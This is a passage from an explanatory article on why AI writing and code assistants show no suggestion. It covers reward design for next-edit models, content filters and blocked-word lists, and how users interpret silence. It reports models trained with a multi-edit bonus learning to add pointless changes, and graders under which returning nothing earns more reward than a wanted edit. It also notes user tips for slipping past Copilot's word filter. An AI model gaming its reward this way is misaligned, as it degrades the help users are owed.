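In the recording, the programmer next changed the second line to `return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)`. Nothing in the file shows whether a discount is a fraction, such as 0.1, or an amount of money. The table gives the reward for several answers, using invented ratings. The last two rows use an empty reference instead.

| Reference | Model's answer | Judge's rating | Reward |
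|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by `(1 - discount)` | Multiply by `(1 - discount)` | 0.9 | 1 |
| Multiply by `(1 - discount)` | Subtract `discount` | 0.6 | 0 |
| Multiply by `(1 - discount)` | No edit | 0.6 | 1 |
| No edit | Multiply by `(1 - discount)` | None needed | 0 |
| No edit | No edit | None needed | 1 |

The subtraction and the empty answer both get 0.6 in the second and third rows, but only the empty answer passes. If a comment above the function said that discounts are fractions, the programmer's intention would be clear, and the judge might rate silence at only 0.2. The model would then have to write an acceptable formula to earn the reward.

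### What the asymmetry teaches

An excellent edit and an acceptable abstention both earn a reward of 1, so editing raises the model's expected reward only when the edit is more likely to pass than an empty answer. The pass marks of 0.5 and 0.8 don't by themselves show how much the grading favours abstaining, because a rating for an abstention and a rating for an edit measure different things.

Suppose the model often meets situations like the discount example, and the reference contains an edit in 60% of them. In those cases, the model's edit passes 80% of the time, and the judge accepts silence half the time. Editing earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Silence earns 0.4 from situations with an empty reference and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the rest, for a total of 0.7. The model learns to return nothing, even though the programmer usually went on to make an edit.

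If the judge failed every empty answer where the reference contained an edit, returning nothing would score only 0.4 and the model would learn to edit. The lenient pass mark therefore matters most when the programmer probably wants a change but the model can't tell which one. It has little effect when the intention is clear, because the judge should fail an empty answer anyway, which also keeps the model from learning to return nothing all the time.

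The grader is lenient only toward silence. When the reference contains an edit, the grader may also accept silence as reasonable, but when the reference is empty, it fails any edit, even a correct and useful one. The programmer might have welcomed some of those edits. This matters more if the labels are unreliable, as they could be when someone has inferred from a recording that the programmer wanted nothing. In Cursor's scheme, by contrast, an accepted suggestion always scores higher than silence, and the user decides whether to accept it.

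Reinforcement learning seemed to make Copilot's model more selective. In a replay of past situations, the model dropped 2.23 previously rejected suggestions for every previously accepted one, up from 1.59 before the training, although the teams had tuned the judge on the same recordings.

The teams also tried a bonus for answers that contained several edits. Models trained with it learned to add pointless changes, such as trivial comments, and were typically less selective about when to return nothing. The teams removed the bonus, although they had compared only nine candidate models of each kind and the groups also differed in other ways.

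### Separating the training stages

*Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what each stage of training contributes. It describes a diffusion model from ByteDance, which revises many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The model starts with the existing code, marks each token to keep, delete or replace, and marks where to insert new ones. It repeats this until the code stops changing. To return no edit, it keeps every token.

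Even when a programmer makes an edit, most tokens stay the same, so a model that changes nothing still gets most of them right. To counter this, Xu and colleagues gave insertions, deletions and replacements five times the weight of other tokens during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The same imbalance may be part of why GitHub's first model was cautious about suggesting edits.

Xu and colleagues first trained the model on commits and then fine-tuned it on examples of edit prediction. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct edits from 51 to 60 out of 122 but left the number of correct silences at 248 out of 278. Adding reinforcement learning raised correct silences to 268, but correct edits only to 61. An alternative to reinforcement learning, which trained the model to prefer the right edit to a wrong one it had produced, raised correct silences to 257 and left correct edits at 60.

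In this case, supervised training mainly improved the edits, while the later stages mainly improved the model's decisions about when to return no edit. This fits GitHub's reason for adding reinforcement learning to its own next edit model, which is that supervised fine-tuning shows a model good edits but can't explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own edits and gets a low score for unwanted ones.

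The form of the reward may also have encouraged silence. ByteDance's model received the reward only if its final code matched the target exactly. A sensible edit can fail this test because of a variable name, but when no edit is needed, the model only has to leave the code unchanged. Silence is often the safer choice when the model is unsure. Copilot's grader accepts edits that differ from the reference but is lenient about silence, so it also encourages caution, though in a different way.

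### Too eager or too cautious

The same model might interrupt a programmer halfway through a word and then miss an obvious change to the next function. Training it on more no-edit examples of any kind will probably make it suggest fewer edits overall, which reduces the interruptions but makes it miss more useful changes. Better-chosen examples can help with both problems, as Duvvur and colleagues found when they added half-typed names to the training data.

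Training can also produce a model that judges situations well but has a higher or lower certainty threshold for making a suggestion than a particular user would like. In Duvvur and colleagues' work, users still rejected distant suggestions more often than ordinary ones after the first round of retraining. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close to where the programmer's cursor went next and to penalise needless jumps. Rejections fell, and users wrote more code with the feature.

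No setting will suit everyone, though. Some developers told GitHub that next edit suggestions appeared too early, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. GitHub compares this disagreement to programmers' long-running argument over indenting code with tabs or spaces. It has mostly looked for a default that suits most people, and it made the model suggest edits less readily by adding no-edit examples and adjusting the thresholds for showing suggestions.

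These developers' preferences correspond to different values of t in Cursor's reward. A model trained with a single value will treat them all the same way unless it has information about what they prefer.

Copilot's status bar now has an eagerness option that lets users trade the frequency of suggestions against their relevance, according to a changelog reproduced by CoCalc, an online computing service. The Microsoft teams are also adding a way for the unified model to consider how often a developer wants suggestions and how large they should be. GitHub has explored a version that would adjust automatically, based on which suggestions a user accepts, dismisses or ignores. Users wouldn't have to find a setting, but those who reject many suggestions could get stuck with few, as can happen with filters that rely on past acceptances.

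## Silence caused by word lists and content rules

An inline assistant may withhold a suggestion that the user would almost certainly accept, because a rule forbids the word or the subject. Such rules apply regardless of how likely the suggestion is to be right, so a better model or a lower acceptance threshold would not make the suggestion appear. Companies usually justify these rules by the offence or harm a wrong suggestion could cause. Users often learn of a rule only when someone outside the company notices that something is missing.

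### Words the iPhone would not correct

Michael Keller, a journalist at the Daily Beast, often misspelled "abortion" while working on stories about abortion access in the United States. He told Florsheim, in *Why iPhones Don't Know How to Spell 'Abortion'*, that his iPhone never offered the right spelling, so he set out to learn whether other words had the same problem.

The Daily Beast's *The Apple ‘Kill List’* (2013) describes the test, which covered the spelling checker in iOS 6, the iPhone software of the time:

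1. A program entered two misspellings of each of roughly 250,000 words into a simulator that behaved like a new iPhone.
2. A second program opened the menu of suggested corrections, as a user would, and recorded the results.
3. About 20,000 words looked suspect, and the team tried 12 more misspellings of each.
4. A word went on the final list if none of its 14 misspellings brought up the right correction.

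Keller also checked suspect words on real iPhones, which he had restored to factory settings so that nobody's earlier typing could affect the result.

The final list had over 14,000 words that the phone recognised when they were spelled correctly but never offered as corrections. Most were rare or technical, such as "nephrotoxin" and "sempstress", but dozens were not, and many of those concerned sensitive subjects, such as "abortion", "rape", "murder", "suicide" and "bullet". The phone still underlined "abortiom" in red, but the menu had no suggestions. This is a milder failure than leaving the error unflagged, because the writer at least knows to look the word up.

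Apple declined to comment, so the cause is uncertain. One explanation was that Apple had left out uncommon words because phones had limited storage. That might account for "nephrotoxin", but the same phone correctly suggested "abomasum" (a cow's fourth stomach) and "pigsticker", which people surely type less often than "murder". The Daily Beast also points out that an older version of iOS completed "abortion" and "rape" correctly, although that was autocorrect, a different feature from the one tested.

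A deliberate list seems the more likely explanation for the missing sensitive words. The industry did use such lists. Aaron Sheedy of Nuance Communications, which makes keyboard software, called them "kill lists" and said that phones bound for mainland China carried one specific to that country. But the test could not show that Apple had one, and the thousands of rare words may have been missing for a more ordinary reason.

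Apple's autocorrect had the opposite problem with swear words: it replaced them, most famously with "duck". NPR's *'What the duck' no more* (2023) reports that Apple promised to end this in iOS 17, using a language model that learns which words a person uses and leaves them alone. Autocorrect should stay silent when someone means to swear. The announcement was about swearing, however, so it is unclear whether an iPhone will now offer a correction for the misspelling "abortiom".

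### Copilot's blocked words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, analysed a list of 1,170 blocked words in GitHub Copilot. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes that a program can compare with the hash of a new word but that can't be directly turned back into words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list contained offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". Dolan-Gavitt thought the method crude and suspected that some words were blocked more to avoid embarrassment than to protect people from offensive text.

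The list applied to the programmer's input as well as to Copilot's output, and the input rule is much the more disruptive of the two. An output rule hides a suggestion that contains a listed word. An input rule stops all suggestions while the word is in the prompt, even if the next line has nothing to do with it. Suppose "gender" were on the list and a programmer had written this:

```python
def average_age(patients, gender):
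    ages = [p.age for p in patients if p.gender == gender]
    return
```

The input rule would block the obvious completion, `sum(ages) / len(ages)`, even though it is inoffensive. Copilot also draws on related files for its prompt, so the word that triggers the rule might not be in the file the user is viewing.

Programmers described much the same behaviour in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's discussion forum. One user complained that completions stopped in code containing words such as "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic customer categories. No reply in the archived thread is marked as GitHub's, and users had to guess at the reason. One supposed that GitHub feared what a model trained on biased data might write about gender, and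 another blamed American politics. A third suggested disguising the word, perhaps by putting `x_` in front of it.

The claim that Copilot also refuses to help when names for transactional data begin with `trans_` comes from an anonymous post, *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*, which circulated on the social network Lemmy around early 2025. The claim is plausible, but a filter that compares whole words would have to split names at underscores to find "trans" in `trans_total`. It would then also find "gender" in `x_gender`, so adding `x_` would not hide the word.

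Replies to the post disagree. Someone who worked in school technology still lost completions whenever the code dealt with gender or ethnicity, while another user had recently noticed no trouble with census data. A third thought the claim was out of date, but turned out to have been thinking of Copilot's chat feature. Another user then posted an example of autocomplete failing on a script that involved gender.

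It is unclear whether these words still stop Copilot in 2026. As of July 2026, GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions describes filters that scan prompts and responses for harmful or offensive content, but it doesn't list specific words. It also mentions a mandatory refusal response for requests that may break the content rules, without specifying whether the programmer sees it. GitHub's troubleshooting guide covers excluded files but not blocked words, so someone whose completions stop at `gender` won't find the reason there.

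### What the programmer sees when a filter acts

Copilot has several other content filters. Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that GitHub's servers check each prompt for toxic language, relevance to programming and attempts to trick the model, and send it to the model only if it passes every check. The servers then check the model's answer. The table combines his account with GitHub's documentation. "Nothing" in the first row is an inference from users' reports.

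| What sets off the filter | What Copilot does | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language in the prompt | Does not call the model | Nothing |
| An email address, IP address or password in the suggestion | Cuts the suggestion short or discards it | A shorter suggestion, or nothing |
| An insecure coding pattern | Blocks the suggestion and looks for an alternative | A different suggestion, or nothing |
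| A match with public code, if the user or employer has chosen to block matches | Discards the suggestion and tries the next one | A different suggestion, or nothing |
| A file that an administrator has excluded | Offers no inline suggestions in that file | Nothing at the cursor, and a line through the status icon |

The filter for public code compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions match. Salva adds that matches are most common in new projects and files, where Copilot has little context. Beginners probably trigger the filter more often than most users. GitHub's documentation demonstrates a match with FizzBuzz, a standard exercise about printing numbers, because the usual solution is so common in public code. With blocking on, a learner who starts that exercise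 may get an unusual solution or no suggestion.

If the user allows matches, accepting one adds a log entry with the source and any licence GitHub has found. GitHub generates no such references in block mode, so the user gets less information. Some employees can't change the setting, because GitHub applies the employer's choice to everyone who has Copilot through certain company plans.

The filter for insecure code is perhaps the best justified of these filters, since a programmer in a hurry could easily accept a flaw without noticing. When GitHub announced it in 2023, it mainly targeted passwords written into code and injection flaws, which let an attacker insert database commands or file paths. The filter uses language models to recognise these patterns even in unfinished code. It inspects only Copilot's suggestions, so a programmer who sees no suggestion and types the same insecure line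 by hand gets no warning from it.

Exclusion is the only rule in the table with a visible sign, but the sign doesn't show all its effects. GitHub also stops using an excluded file to inform suggestions in other files, so completions there may get worse while the icon looks normal. Exclusion patterns can also match more files than an administrator intended. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* gives the example `secret*`, which covers every file whose name begins with those letters and so would also exclude `secretary.py`. The same page tells administrators to test a new rule by making the same edit in an ordinary file, where a suggestion should appear, and in an excluded file, where none should. A suggestion in the ordinary file rules out a dead connection as the cause of silence in the excluded one.

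### Gendered pronouns in Gmail

Gmail's Smart Compose finishes sentences as people type. In January 2018 a Google researcher wrote "I am meeting an investor next week", and the feature suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Reuters' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’* reports that the team of about 15 tried several workarounds, found none that was both free of bias and worthwhile, and banned gendered pronouns from suggestions. Google told Mashable that the ban was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May. The public learned of the ban in November, when Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, described it to Reuters.

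Lambert's reason was that gender is "a big, big thing" to get wrong, and Horvitz's threshold for giving help, L/(G + L), shows why that can be enough to justify silence. Suppose a correct "him" saves the writer half a second (the gain, G), and a wrong one is as annoying as losing a minute (the loss, L). The tool should then suggest "him" only if it is at least 60/60.5, or about 99%, sure. No model can be that sure of an investor's sex from that sentence, so the tool should show nothing.

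In "My mother called and I told", however, the next word is very probably "her". A filter based on confidence could allow that suggestion, but the ban hides it too. Google accepted this loss because it was small and because the company had found no reliable way to separate the safe cases from the risky ones. Lambert estimated that the rule affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have proposed something, and in each one the writer had to type a few more letters.

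Preventing harm to users was only one of Google's motives for such rules. Its predictive tools also avoided slurs, expletives and tragic events, and they avoided naming the company's business rivals. A writer who saw no suggestion could not tell which motive was the reason.

### Missing predictions about the attack on Trump

A rule similar to the ban on tragic events caused far more trouble in July 2024. Two weeks after a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, people noticed that Google's search box would not complete phrases about the shooting. AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) describes screenshots in which typing "attempted assassination of tr" brought up Harry Truman but not Trump, and "president donald" brought up "president donald duck".

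Many took this for deliberate suppression. Donald Trump Jr. called it "intentional election interference" (Fox Business, *Google feature omits search results for failed Trump assassination*, 2024). In a letter to Google's chief executive, US senator Roger Marshall (2024) called it censorship of conservative voices.

Google replied that nobody had removed the predictions by hand. In a letter to Marshall, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2024), an advocacy group critical of the company, Google said its systems block predictions about hypothetical political violence against current figures. The rule covers categories of searches, not particular events. Google's systems were out of date, so they still treated an assassination attempt on Trump as hypothetical after one took place on 13 July.

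This explanation fits the missing assassination predictions well. Completed searches also returned plenty of results about the attack, which would be odd if the aim were to hide it. The rule is a weaker explanation for "president donald", a phrase that doesn't mention violence. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told AP that autocomplete may miss recent searches if it averages over a long period, but people had been searching for President Donald Trump for years. The violence rule was therefore probably not the only cause, though this isn't evidence of political intent. Both experts whom AP asked about it thought bias in such a system would be extremely difficult to prove from outside.

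In September, Marshall quoted Google's admission that users had had an "inadequate" experience, but still asked a Senate committee to summon the company's chief executive.

### Weighing the harm against the gaps

Google defended its search box by saying that autocomplete saves time but people "can always search for whatever they want". That is a fair description of the direct effect on the user, and it applies to Smart Compose too. When either product shows no suggestion, the user has to type a few more characters, whereas a wrong suggestion could be cruel or insulting.

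Copilot's word list is harder to defend on these grounds. The programmer has already typed `gender`, so blocking the input doesn't protect them from the word, and it can remove every suggestion in the surrounding code. The block also falls on people whose ordinary work involves the word, such as those who maintain school records or patient data. GitHub could answer that the danger lies in what the model might add. A function that lowers a salary according to gender contains no slur for an output filter to catch, so blocking the whole subject may have been the only simple protection in 2021. That argument has weakened because by 2023 GitHub was using language models to spot insecure code in context, and a similar check could presumably judge a suggestion about gender by what the code does.

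A company has decent reasons not to publish a list of slurs or make its filter easy to evade. Those reasons justify keeping the words private, but they don't justify hiding the fact that a filter has acted. A short notice could disclose that without naming the word. Without a notice, a programmer may spend an afternoon reinstalling an extension that already works or, like the users on GitHub's forum, settle on a political explanation that nobody from the company has corrected.

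## What users conclude from an absent suggestion

Users can draw a conclusion from a missing suggestion only if they notice it is missing, and there is little evidence on how often they do. For code completion, the most relevant evidence is a small survey in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. In the summer of 2026, during an internal trial of the unified model, the Microsoft teams asked about 200 of the most active users who had it how the quality of that week's suggestions compared with earlier weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no difference, three thought suggestions had improved and none thought they had got worse.

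The trial users may well have seen fewer ghost text suggestions that week. In a public A/B experiment, the finished model and its new editor settings displayed 12% fewer of them per user than the previous set-up, although they displayed more suggestions of other kinds. If the trial users did see fewer, nobody who replied thought this made the tool worse.

The survey is weak evidence about whether users noticed missing suggestions, though. It measured perceived quality, and someone can notice that a few suggestions are missing without thinking that quality has changed. Only one in eight of the people approached replied. They all knew they were in an experiment and had to compare the week with their memory of earlier ones. The teams did not survey the control group, so it is unknown how many users of the old model would also have reported no change. With only 25 replies, as many as 11% of users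 could have perceived a decline without any of them appearing in the sample.

Six of the 16 free-text answers were about friction, such as suggestions that intercepted the Tab key or appeared during typing, compared with the two complaints about missing suggestions mentioned in the first section. That imbalance isn't surprising, since a missing suggestion doesn't get in the user's way or change the screen. People noticed a missing suggestion when they had a strong reason to expect one, for instance when they were already repeating an edit upward through a file.

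*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) reports that when Meta's CodeCompose began to offer longer suggestions, which took longer to generate, programmers waiting for one couldn't predict whether it would appear. This frustrated them and made the system seem unreliable until Meta added a progress indicator.

A thread on JetBrains' support forum, *AI Assistant code completion does almost nothing. Normal?*, shows that a user can notice a lack of suggestions and still be unsure what it means. The programmer who started it had used JetBrains' AI Assistant in several languages for a couple of weeks and had seen only a handful of suggestions and no error messages. The silence stood out because Copilot, which the programmer had used for three months, had suggested something for almost every line. The first two replies complained about the quality of the AI's help, and neither mentioned settings.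 The programmer later discovered that automatic inline suggestions had to be enabled separately for each project, and assumed that this was the cause. This user had suspected a fault from the start and still needed some luck to find an explanation, though this is only one person's experience.

### What an unmarked sentence is worth

Someone who leaves a sentence alone because a checker hasn't marked it is assuming that the sentence has no fault because the checker found none. This is an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks traditionally list as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some arguments from ignorance are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

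How strongly a missing suggestion indicates that a sentence is sound depends on how often the checker leaves faulty sentences unmarked compared with sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences contain a fault, and the checker marks 60% of the faulty sentences and wrongly marks 5% of the sound ones. It leaves 40 faulty and 855 sound sentences unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked sentence contains a fault is 40/895, or about 4.5%, down from 10% before the check.

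Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any checker. If f is the share of sentences with a fault, d the share of faulty sentences that the checker marks and a the share of sound sentences that it wrongly marks, then

P(fault | no mark) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

A missing red line is evidence that the text is correct. In this example, it more than halves the risk of a fault, but a writer who relies on it completely will still let through 40 of every 100 faults.

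This assumes that the checker is on. Suppose instead that it is off 30% of the time without the writer's knowledge. It never examines 300 of the 1,000 sentences, including 30 faulty ones, and it misses 28 of the 70 faulty sentences it does examine. That leaves 58 faulty sentences among about 927 unmarked ones, or 6.3%.

The table shows how the result changes with the checker's abilities. The share of faulty sentences is 10% throughout.

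| Checker | Faulty sentences left unmarked | Sound sentences left unmarked | Chance of a fault in an unmarked sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Off 30% of the time | 58% | 96.5% | 6.3% |
| Marks 90% of faults | 10% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Marks 20% of faults | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Wrongly marks 20% of sound sentences | 40% | 80% | 5.3% |
| Cannot detect this kind of fault | 95% | 95% | 10% |

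The detection rate affects the chance of a fault in an unmarked sentence far more than the false alarm rate does. Quadrupling the false alarm rate, from 5% to 20%, raises that chance by less than one percentage point. But false alarms are the mistakes users can see. A writer who is tired of pointless red lines may decide that the checker is useless, although the absence of a mark is nearly as informative as it would be with fewer false alarms. Another writer may trust a checker that never raises a false alarm, without realising that it misses most faults.

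In the last row, the checker marks faulty sentences no more often than sound ones, so a missing mark gives no reassurance. A simple spelling checker treats homophones this way, since "witch" is a correctly spelled word even when the writer meant "which". *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* found that a spelling checker helped all participants make fewer spelling errors, but not fewer homophone errors. A missing mark can therefore be good evidence that a word contains no typing mistake without being evidence that it is the right word.

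A long stretch of unmarked text is less reassuring than it looks, because it suggests that the checker may be off. When the checker in the first example is on, it marks 10.5% of all sentences, rightly or wrongly, so 20 sentences in a row would go unmarked only about 11% of the time. When it is off, every sentence goes unmarked. If the writer began with a 30% suspicion that the checker was off for the whole document, 20 unmarked sentences should raise that suspicion to about 80%. Each of those sentences then has about an 8.9% chance of containing a fault, close to the 10% that applies with no checker at all. A single red line anywhere in the document would show that the checker was on and lower the figure for unmarked sentences to 4.5%. The writer should therefore trust the unmarked sentences more in a document that has a few red lines than in one that has none.

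### What a blank line of code is worth

When a suggester shows nothing, it is harder to tell what that indicates. The code may be unusual, the model may have had low confidence in its answer, a rule may have blocked the suggestion, or the tool may have stopped working. Each would justify a different reaction from the programmer, and only the first two relate to the code.

A single missing suggestion is hardly any evidence that the tool is broken, because a working tool often shows nothing. In JetBrains' editors, as the first section described, about 69 of every 100 model calls display no suggestion. A long run of missing suggestions across different files and languages is much better evidence, and the programmer on the JetBrains forum was right to be suspicious after two weeks. A long run in a single file is harder to interpret, because an excluded file or an obscure programming language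 could also cause it.

Low confidence is at best weak evidence that something is wrong with the code. Sun and colleagues found that unhelpful completions often followed code with meaningless names or no visible purpose, so an absent suggestion might hint that a colleague would also struggle to follow the code. But code can also be hard to predict because it correctly does something new. And a model might complete a common bug with high confidence because the bug appears so often in public code.

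The Dart programmers mentioned earlier, who used completion to check their code, probably had better reason to read meaning into a missing suggestion than users of a language model do. When an editor builds its list of completions from the names that a program declares, a valid method is almost certain to be on the list, so its absence suggests a mistake. A language model isn't guaranteed to suggest a valid method, and programmers who bring the habit over from older tools could misread a blank as a warning.

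Some rules block suggestions regardless of the code's quality, but a programmer who doesn't know about them may take a missing suggestion for the model's opinion of the code. Some of these rules block words such as `gender`, and others depend on layout. In 2023, according to *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Meta's CodeCompose showed no suggestion if there was code to the right of the cursor, apart from closing brackets and similar characters. If a programmer wrote `total = add(price)` and then went back to put another argument in front of `price`, CodeCompose would suggest nothing, however obvious the argument was. Meta limited suggestions to the end of a line to avoid moving existing code while people typed, but to the programmer, CodeCompose might simply have seemed bad at function arguments.

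Users can learn the most from a missing suggestion when one was almost certain to appear. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a study of how people learn from absences, uses Bayes' rule to derive the general principle that the less probable an absence is, the more salient it should be and the more it should affect what people infer. An experienced user can apply this by starting a line that the tool has completed many times. If nothing appears, a fault or a block becomes much more likely. A newcomer has no such line to try, so they have little basis for any conclusion.

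### How people read a missing warning

The closest experiments on how people interpret an absent mark come from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a social network attaches warnings to only some false headlines. Fact-checkers may have approved a headline without a warning or never looked at it, just as an inline assistant may have found no problem in an unmarked sentence or never checked it.

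Pennycook and colleagues' formal model resembles the calculation for the checker. Readers start with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. Whatever the exact values, a reader who follows Bayes' rule should believe a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't. They call the increase in belief when there is no warning the implied truth effect.

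In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. The other saw labels on half the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, this second group gave the unlabeled false headlines an average rating of 0.229, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no warnings. The increase was small, about a third as large as the effect of the warnings themselves. The researchers also asked some participants what a missing label meant. About half said that nobody had checked the headline yet, but 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified it.

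In the second experiment, which used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red over the picture, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers told the warning group that headlines without a stamp included both unchecked ones and ones found to be true. Even so, they would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% when there were no stamps. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the effect reversed slightly.

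Some of this reasoning was sound. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines in the warning group were true, or 80%, compared with half of the headlines overall. People were right to trust unstamped headlines more, though this also made them more likely to believe the four false ones. When both stamps were used, four true and four false headlines had no stamp, so a missing stamp no longer indicated whether a headline was true. In the first experiment, however, 21.5% of people mistakenly took a missing label as proof that someone had checked the headline.

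Most checkers resemble the warning-only condition, since they underline suspect words but don't mark the words that have passed. The comparison is limited because people reading political headlines are judging other people's claims, while writers are judging their own text and may have a better idea of where they tend to go wrong. Writers have also used spelling checkers for years and will have seen them miss things. Some implied correctness effect is reasonable to expect with checkers, but the headline experiments can't show how large it is.

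### What users believe about writing aids

To use the Bayes calculation, even roughly, a writer needs some idea of how many faults the checker catches. Zijlstra and Payne (2025), in *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, tested how people respond to spelling and grammar advice. Participants made a series of judgements about language with help from a fictional text-editing aid whose reliability differed between groups. Zijlstra and Payne analysed the results with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general leaning towards one response. In this study, that leaning, known as bias, was the willingness to accept the aid's advice.

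Bias differed significantly between the groups. It also depended on how much participants had trusted similar systems before the task, but there was no evidence that it depended on how capable they had felt beforehand. Participants were overconfident overall, although they were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. Those with a more reliable aid felt more confident when they accepted its advice than when they rejected it.

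Zijlstra's doctoral thesis, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* (2022), reports five experiments in which people judged whether a sentence was correct or which of two similar sentences was better. Users could tell how well an automated aid was performing without being told whether its advice was right, and they were more willing to accept advice from a better aid. They still underused a highly reliable aid, perhaps partly because most people thought their own ability was above average.

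This is encouraging for cases where the aid gives advice. Users presumably judged the aid by comparing its advice with their own knowledge of the language, which they can't do when it gives none. A writer can estimate how often a checker misses errors only by spotting some of them. Good spellers can do this, but someone who believes that "seperate" is correct won't notice when a checker misses it. The people who most need to know the detection rate are therefore the least able to estimate it. *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword* (Wei and Nishimoto, 2026) provides some indirect support for this worry. It reports that everyday use of a spelling checker was associated with worse spelling only among people who detected and corrected few of their errors.

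An obvious remedy is to explain to users how the tool works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* by asking 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five continuations at a time. The researchers arranged for two of every five continuations to contain a spelling or grammar mistake. Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including that it filtered the language model's suggestions before showing them.

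Rismani and colleagues expected the longer explanation to make people more careful. Participants who saw it understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept flawed suggestions more often. The researchers think this may be overtrust, in which people who feel they understand a system rely on it too much. Hearing about a filter might have added to the overtrust if participants assumed the filter removed mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

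Language could also account for some of the extra errors, because two thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but in groups of 24 an imbalance of that size could still matter. An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with flawed suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one. The later result is a reason to doubt that explanations always help, but it doesn't show that they usually do harm.

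The experiment also can't show how people interpret a missing suggestion, because the assistant made suggestions only when the writer pressed Tab. Writers who saw no suggestion normally knew it was because they hadn't pressed the key.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have withheld inline suggestions from programmers and then asked them how they interpreted the absence. An experiment with Microsoft Word's checker, described in the next section, comes closer because it included errors that the program left unmarked.

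In coding, the closest study to this question is probably *Need Help?* (2024), which compared versions of a proactive programming assistant. One version waited less time before offering help and so showed far more suggestions. When suggestions came too often, participants were less likely to use them and could easily become distracted. The experiment therefore supports showing fewer suggestions, but it didn't measure what participants thought when none appeared.

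A direct test would have to hide suggestions at random from programmers who had reason to expect them, then compare what they believed about the absence with its actual cause. Asking "Why do you think nothing appeared?" draws attention to a gap the programmer might never have noticed. Researchers would therefore also need to track behavior, such as how long people wait at a blank line, whether they request a suggestion by hand, and whether they go back to check code the tool left alone.

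## How over-reliance on silence forms

A business letter used in a University of Pittsburgh proofreading experiment contained the sentence "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Microsoft Word seemed to take "Bales" for a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have". It did not mark "rolls", which should have been "roles". A writer could go wrong by following the bad advice, or by leaving "rolls" alone because Word had not marked it.

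Researchers who study how people work with machines call following bad advice a commission error and leaving "rolls" alone an omission error. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) takes the term "omission error" from the psychologist Linda Skitka and uses it to mean failing to act because an automated tool did not detect or indicate a problem.

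Compliance is the habit of acting when a tool gives a warning, and reliance is the habit of holding back when it gives none. Researchers usually credit this distinction to Joachim Meyer's work on warning systems. Both habits are sensible when the tool is right. False alarms should make people comply less, and missed problems should make them rely less, but only if they find out about the misses.

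### Strong writers and Word's checker

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, ran the experiment with colleagues and published the full results in 2005. They recruited 65 students (33 undergraduates and 32 graduates) and divided them by verbal scores on admissions tests into 33 strong writers and 32 weak ones. Everyone edited the same letter in Word 2003, 37 with spelling and grammar checking on and 28 with it off.

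The letter contained five real errors that Word marked, five correct passages that Word wrongly marked, and five real errors that Word left unmarked, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers counted how many errors of each type remained after editing.

| Type of item | Checking off | Checking on |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors that Word marked | Weak writers left many more than strong writers | Both groups left fewer, and the gap between them closed |
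| Correct text that Word marked | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did much worse |
| Unflagged errors | Strong writers left far fewer than weak writers | Strong writers left about twice as many as with checking off, and lost their advantage |

In Galletta's study, unflagged errors hurt strong writers more than weak ones, because strong writers could find errors like "role-out" on their own but often didn't with the checker on. Galletta's team had expected weak writers to suffer more because they would put more faith in unmarked text. The researchers thought strong writers had stopped looking for errors and left the job to Word. They also suggested that people are quick to believe a checker that finds nothing, because doing so spares them further work.

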